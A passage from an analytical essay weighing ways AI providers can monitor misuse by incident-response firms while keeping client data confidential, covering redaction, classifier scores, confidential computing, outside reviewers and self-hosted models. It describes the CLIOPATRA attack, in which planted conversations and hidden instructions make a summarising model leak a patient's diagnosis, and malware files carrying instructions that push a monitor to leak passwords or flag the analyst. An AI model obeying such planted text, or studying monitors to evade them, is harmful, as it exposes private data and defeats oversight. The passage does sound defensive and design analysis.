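That search can fail on the ransomware file because the program may not store hostnames as plain text. The attackers may have encrypted them in a block that the program decrypts only when it runs, or stored them with a zero byte after every letter. If the analyst finds a name, the replacement has to fill the same space, because the program finds its data by position and a shorter name would shift everything after it. Even a careful edit changes the file's hash, so the edited copy no longer matches the hash in other investigators' reports, and it may fail a check that the malware runs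 on itself.

Redaction can also remove the evidence the analyst is looking for. If the configuration lists BACKUP-02 first among the machines to encrypt, the attackers had probably studied the network and chosen to destroy the backups first. Replacing that name with HOST-7 hides this from the model. The firm could write BACKUP-SERVER-A instead, which preserves the meaning but reveals a little more. It would also have to number the people, because Privacy Filter's standard output gives every person the same label, and an analyst can't trace an intruder through a log in which all users have one name. OpenAI warns that the filter may also remove harmless hashes, and investigators rely on hashes to identify malicious files. Often it would be easier to extract the few functions that disable backups and send only those.

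Redaction weakens the provider's live screening only a little, because the attack code and commands are still there, but they also keep triggering false alarms about the firm's work. Redaction does remove the victim's name, which the provider can use to connect the steps of a campaign and work out whom to warn. Attackers can download the same filter and use it to hide their targets. Redaction helps least with the draft notes, because the sensitive part is the opinion that the hospital was careless, and no filter for personal data will mark an opinion.

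### Keeping scores or summaries instead of text

A provider can read the text in memory while the model answers, write a short record and discard the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for individual requests under zero data retention, recording classifier results. Neither has published how many attacks it would miss if it kept only those results. A written summary would carry more information than a classifier score. Anthropic has used summaries since 2024 in a system called Clio, which helped it find a malware developer.

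The system described in *Clio* (2024) has a language model remove personal details and then discards groups of conversations that are too small. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, set out the steps:

1. A small model reduces each conversation to a short description, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and drops any group below a minimum size, for example 50 conversations.
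3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary of each remaining group from a sample of its descriptions.
4. Another model grades the summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and summaries graded 3 or higher pass.

They then attacked a local copy of the system. The attacker knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker submits 49 near-identical conversations that mention those facts, one short of the minimum group size, so the system keeps the group only if the patient's real conversation joins it. The attacker also hides instructions in the planted text for the summarising model to include the disease. With synthetic medical chats mixed into real ones, the attack extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer. The grading model missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often when the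 system processed more conversations, up to 100,000.

Anthropic questioned how practical the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. In August 2026 it let outside researchers run studies on Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published some summaries. It reported that independent testers could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers' audit did not consider an outside researcher who plants conversations, although the new access gives such a person both the means and a motive. This criticism is fair, but the attacker must be able to see the summaries, and a provider could choose not to share the summaries it uses to monitor misuse.

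Defenders have a different reason to worry about hidden instructions. The hospital's analyst uploads files that criminals wrote, and the criminals can plant text in them for any model that reads them. Instructions in the ransomware might make a summarising monitor include the stolen passwords in its record or describe the analyst as an attacker. A classifier that can output only a fixed category is less likely to reveal the passwords, but it may be just as likely to label the analyst an attacker.

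*Urania* (2025) proposes a stronger protection for summaries, based on differential privacy. Under this mathematical guarantee, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. *Urania* uses it to describe what people in general do with chatbots, and it suits that purpose. It doesn't suit a search for one attacker. If a system protected each whole account in this way, its flags would have to obey

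P(flag | malicious account) ≤ e^ε × P(flag | harmless account)

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the system could catch at most 2.7% of malicious accounts. To catch 95% of them at the same false-alarm rate, ε would have to be at least ln 95, or about 4.6, which allows one account's data to change the probability of a flag 95-fold. A useful misuse monitor has to react strongly to a single account's data, which differential privacy is designed to prevent.

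Scores avoid most of these problems because they carry so little information. With ten categories and five levels of severity, a score has 50 possible values, while a 12-character hostname made of letters and digits has about 4.7 × 10^18. No single score can reveal the hostname, but a series of 11 could, because it has slightly more possible combinations than the hostname does. A classifier that works as described would never encode a hostname this way, but a customer who can't inspect the classifier has to trust that it doesn't.

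The timing of requests is more likely to reveal client information. A burst of malware scores on its own suggests that one of the firm's clients is under attack. If a hospital later announces that ransomware struck that weekend, anyone who has the records can guess who hired the firm and how long the work lasted. The provider could keep only weekly totals, but it would then lose the speed and order of requests, which are some of the best signs of an automated attack.

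### Running the monitor in hardware that outsiders can check

Encryption protects text on a disk or a network, but the protection normally ends when a model processes the prompt (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Customer-managed keys don't change that. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, OpenAI asks the customer's key service to unlock a data key and then decrypts the stored data itself. If the customer withdraws its key, OpenAI can typically keep decrypting the data for up to an hour.

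Confidential computing keeps the text encrypted in the computer's memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area of the processor, which administrators of the machine can't read. Remote attestation lets a customer check what runs there. A monitored request would work like this:

1. The provider publishes its software and a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. When the machine starts, the processor measures the program it has loaded and signs a certificate with a key from the chip's manufacturer.
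3. The firm's computer checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.
4. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected program can open it.
5. The model answers, a classifier in the same protected environment checks the text, and the program releases only a category and a severity.

Confidential computing can also protect the provider's model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design that keeps the model encrypted until the hardware has passed its checks, so whoever runs the machine can't steal it.

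Apple, Google and Meta already use such systems for consumer features. According to the essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Meta runs a separate protected model that checks whether its message summaries meet its standards, so monitoring inside the hardware is possible. For businesses, Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026 and plans to publish the serving software for auditors. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on November 25. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), the company is still adding capacity and has given no date for general release. It has not announced a price either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026).

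The loss of speed seems modest. In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 chips, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries. Some of the researchers worked for Phala, a company that sells protected AI services. The figure does not include any slowdown from running a monitor beside the model.

Attackers have found ways around the protection. In November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI services and watched for anyone who used them. As a result, the marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and that the intruder also got in through the company's monitoring dashboard. At another provider, NEAR AI, the hardware worked,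 but the company had never set a password for an administrative function in the software inside it. An attacker used that function to run malicious code between November 6 and 8.

The underlying idea still holds after both cases, but they show how much it depends on ordinary maintenance. A company that makes an app for NEAR's service had been reviewing NEAR's software since July and reported the missing password in August, but it did not find the two further steps that the attacker used. A weakness in the encryption of a third service, Venice, went unnoticed in four volunteer reviews, one of them by Miller. The firm can check a fingerprint in a fraction of a second, but the check gives little assurance unless someone competent has read the code behind it.

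Other researchers have attacked the attestation itself. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack in which a customer verifies a genuine server but encrypts data for a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the certificate to the connection, and none stopped the attack, which affects Meta's system for WhatsApp. The essay on private AI clouds also cites 2025 research in which physical attacks broke NVIDIA, AMD and Intel protections with less than $1,000 of equipment. An outsider would still have to reach the machine, but the provider and its data-centre company, the parties the hospital wants to keep out, already have it.

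Verification also requires that outsiders can rebuild the program from its source code and get the same fingerprint. When the essay appeared in late 2025, neither Apple nor Meta fully allowed this. *OpenPcc* (2026) argues that Apple's and Google's systems depend on the companies' own hardware and can't serve as a model for others. It proposes an open design that runs on ordinary chips. Misuse monitoring makes openness harder, because attackers could study a published classifier to learn how to avoid it. A provider could keep the classifier secret and publish only the surrounding program, which limits what information can leave. The firm would then know that at most a category and a severity can leave, but not why its work received them.

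Software updates are a harder problem. After a new attack, the provider may want to change its classifier within hours, and every change produces a new fingerprint. If the firm's computers accept updates automatically, the provider can replace the audited program with an unaudited one. If the firm waits for an audit, it goes without either the new protection or the service in the meantime. jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe a strict approach used by a small company, sol. Its customers' software accepts only fingerprints built into the public release and sends nothing if a check fails. The company can't change its server unnoticed, but it must ship a new release to every customer each time it makes a change. A large provider could instead record each change in a public log, which would expose a bad update afterwards but not prevent it.

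Appeals raise the same problem as they do with customer-held logs, because the provider sees a flag without the evidence. A larger model in the protected area could review the flag again, but it would also give a verdict without reasons. For its consumer chats, OpenAI earlier proposed an exception under which a small team might read cases of serious misuse, including cybersecurity threats. The hospital's ransomware would look like such a case. The essay's author doubts that anything would stop a provider from widening the exception, and suggests that the hardware should publish a verifiable count of how often staff use the exception. Tetali also lists incidents among the unsolved problems. Engineers who can't see inside a failing system will want a debugging mode, and a debugging mode left Phala's customers exposed.

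### Giving flagged text to an independent reviewer

When US investigators seize a lawyer's files, they often use a filter team of government staff who aren't working on the case. The team removes the privileged documents and passes the rest to the investigators. Under a similar arrangement for AI logs, the firm would release any automatically flagged conversation to an outside reviewer, who would compare it with the hospital's written authorisation. The reviewer would tell the provider only whether the work was legitimate, was not, or needs further inquiry.

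The provider would get a judgement based on the full text, which neither scores nor sealed hardware can offer. A stranger would still read the hospital's files, but that person would owe the hospital a duty of secrecy and could not do anything else with the files.

Courts have objected to reviewers who are not independent. In 2006, the Sixth Circuit compared a government filter team to a fox guarding a henhouse. The Fourth Circuit objected to one in 2019, after agents investigating a single client seized about 52,000 emails from a Baltimore law firm, 99.8% of which had no apparent connection with that client. It held that a judge, not the prosecutors' colleagues, should decide what was privileged. Reviewers chosen and paid by the AI provider would invite the same objection, and a log covering several clients would contain the same kind of unrelated material.

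A judge can instead appoint a neutral outsider to review seized files. In 2018, a New York judge gave the files seized from Michael Cohen, then a lawyer for Donald Trump, to a retired judge, whose review took about four months. An incident-response firm with a suspended account can't wait even a few days, so the provider and its customers would have to choose reviewers in advance, keep some on call overnight, and leave the account open while the reviewers decide, unless there were signs of an attack in progress.

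The hospital's lawyers could appoint and instruct the reviewer. This would be of limited help with privilege, because the reviewer's job is to satisfy the provider, not to help the lawyers advise. Work-product protection should survive more easily, since a reviewer sworn to secrecy is not the hospital's opponent. The provider might distrust a reviewer chosen by the hospital's lawyers. A joint appointment, with a fee that does not depend on the reviewer's findings, would meet both objections better.

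Because of its cost, the design is practical only for serious flags. At an invented rate of $300 an hour, reviewing all the defenders' false flags in the earlier hypothetical would cost $150,000.

No provider appears to have announced such a scheme for customers' logs. The closest is an OpenAI programme in which outside organisations will work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. The programme has rules on a secure workplace, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, and a reviewer of flags would need similar rules. But the assessors examine how well the monitoring works and do not judge whether a particular customer should have been flagged.

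### Running a model on the firm's own machines

A firm can download an open-weight model, run it on a computer without an internet connection, give it the hospital's files and delete everything when the job ends. No provider receives the text, so the strict contract that forbids disclosure to any third party does not prevent this, no outsider's access could waive privilege, and the hospital has no AI subprocessor to approve. However, the provider also cannot monitor how the firm uses the model.

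The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best commercial ones. It is harder to say how much that matters for malware analysis, because general coding scores don't measure the ability to reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program. Hugging Face's success with an open-weight model is good evidence that such models can analyze logs, but weaker evidence that they can analyze a new ransomware family. A firm can measure the gap by testing both kinds of model on old cases it has already solved, provided the clients agree or the files don't identify anyone.

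That test should count refusals as failures. Suppose a commercial model solves 90% of the tasks it accepts but its safeguards block 30% of requests, while an open model solves 75% and blocks none. The commercial model then solves 63% of all tasks (0.9 × 0.7), compared with the open model's 75%. If trusted access cuts the blocked share to 5%, the commercial model solves 85.5%. These invented figures suggest that a firm with approved access has much less to gain from switching than one without it.

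Hardware is the main expense. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory just to load, which means a server with several specialised chips. One with 27 billion needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good workstation. A small firm could keep the smaller model for confidential notes and rent a server for the rest, but renting brings back a third party, the server's owner. Phala's *Private Inference* offers a compromise by running open-weight models, including one labelled "uncensored", on protected hardware, though its November breach is a reason for caution.

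Self-hosting keeps client data out of outside logs, so it can't leak from them, and no provider can suspend the firm in the middle of an incident. However, the firm takes over every safeguard the provider used to run. The flaw at NEAR AI was in SGLang, free software that many organisations use to run their own models. A firm that installs it without a password could make the same mistake, with fewer people watching. Nobody outside would notice a dishonest employee using the model to plan an attack, so the firm should keep its own log and have a manager check it. Some clients may also refuse a model from a Chinese company, even on a machine with no connection to China.

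The public loses less than it seems when defenders leave commercial providers for models they download. Criminals can download the same models whether or not defenders do, so making defenders stay with commercial providers would not bring those criminals back under monitoring.

### What identity, authorisation and liability can replace

Each of these designs limits what the provider can see, so the provider has to rely more on what it knows about the customer. Identity checks establish who opened an account, but not who is using it. Keys that work only from approved machines make it less likely that an outsider is using the account, but they don't stop a vetted employee with bad intentions.

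Authorisation can be more specific than a general approval for security work. The hospital could sign a file listing which machines the firm may access and on which dates. When an AI agent tried to connect to a machine, a checkpoint on the firm's network would compare the address with the list, block anything outside it and report only "in scope" or "out of scope" to the provider. If a thief used the firm's account to attack a French retailer, the checkpoint would block the first connection, and the provider would not learn the hospital's name.

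If the checkpoint sent the provider hashes of IP addresses instead of the addresses themselves, the provcould recover the addresses by hashing every possible one and comparing the results. IPv4, the older and still common format, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer that tries a billion a second would get through them in under five seconds. The firm can prevent this by mixing a secret that only it holds into each hash. The provider would also need some assurance that a dishonest firm had not altered the checkpoint. Attested hardware is a reasonable way to provide this, because the checkpoint program is small enough to audit properly.

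Such a check suits security testing and repair work, where the agent acts on a particular machine. It helps much less when the analyst asks how the ransomware disables backups, because the question has no target. The written authorisation can show that a client exists and wants malware analysed, but a criminal with a half-finished copy of the ransomware could ask the model the same question during a genuine engagement.

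Making a firm liable for attacks made with its credentials gives it a good reason to guard them, and its insurer may insist on regular checks. But liability applies only after an attack, and it doesn't deter someone who steals the credentials. A small firm could not cover the damage from a large attack, and compensation can't make a patient's diagnosis private again. If liability is unlimited, honest small firms may give up the strongest models while a criminal's front company accepts the terms anyway.

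The hardest case for all three is an employee working on the hospital's breach who asks the model which of the stolen passwords still open other organisations' systems, intending to sell the answer. The employee's identity is correct, the client is real and the firm is insured. Somebody has to read the conversation to see the problem, and a manager at the firm who knows what the hospital asked for could do that without the firm disclosing anything new.
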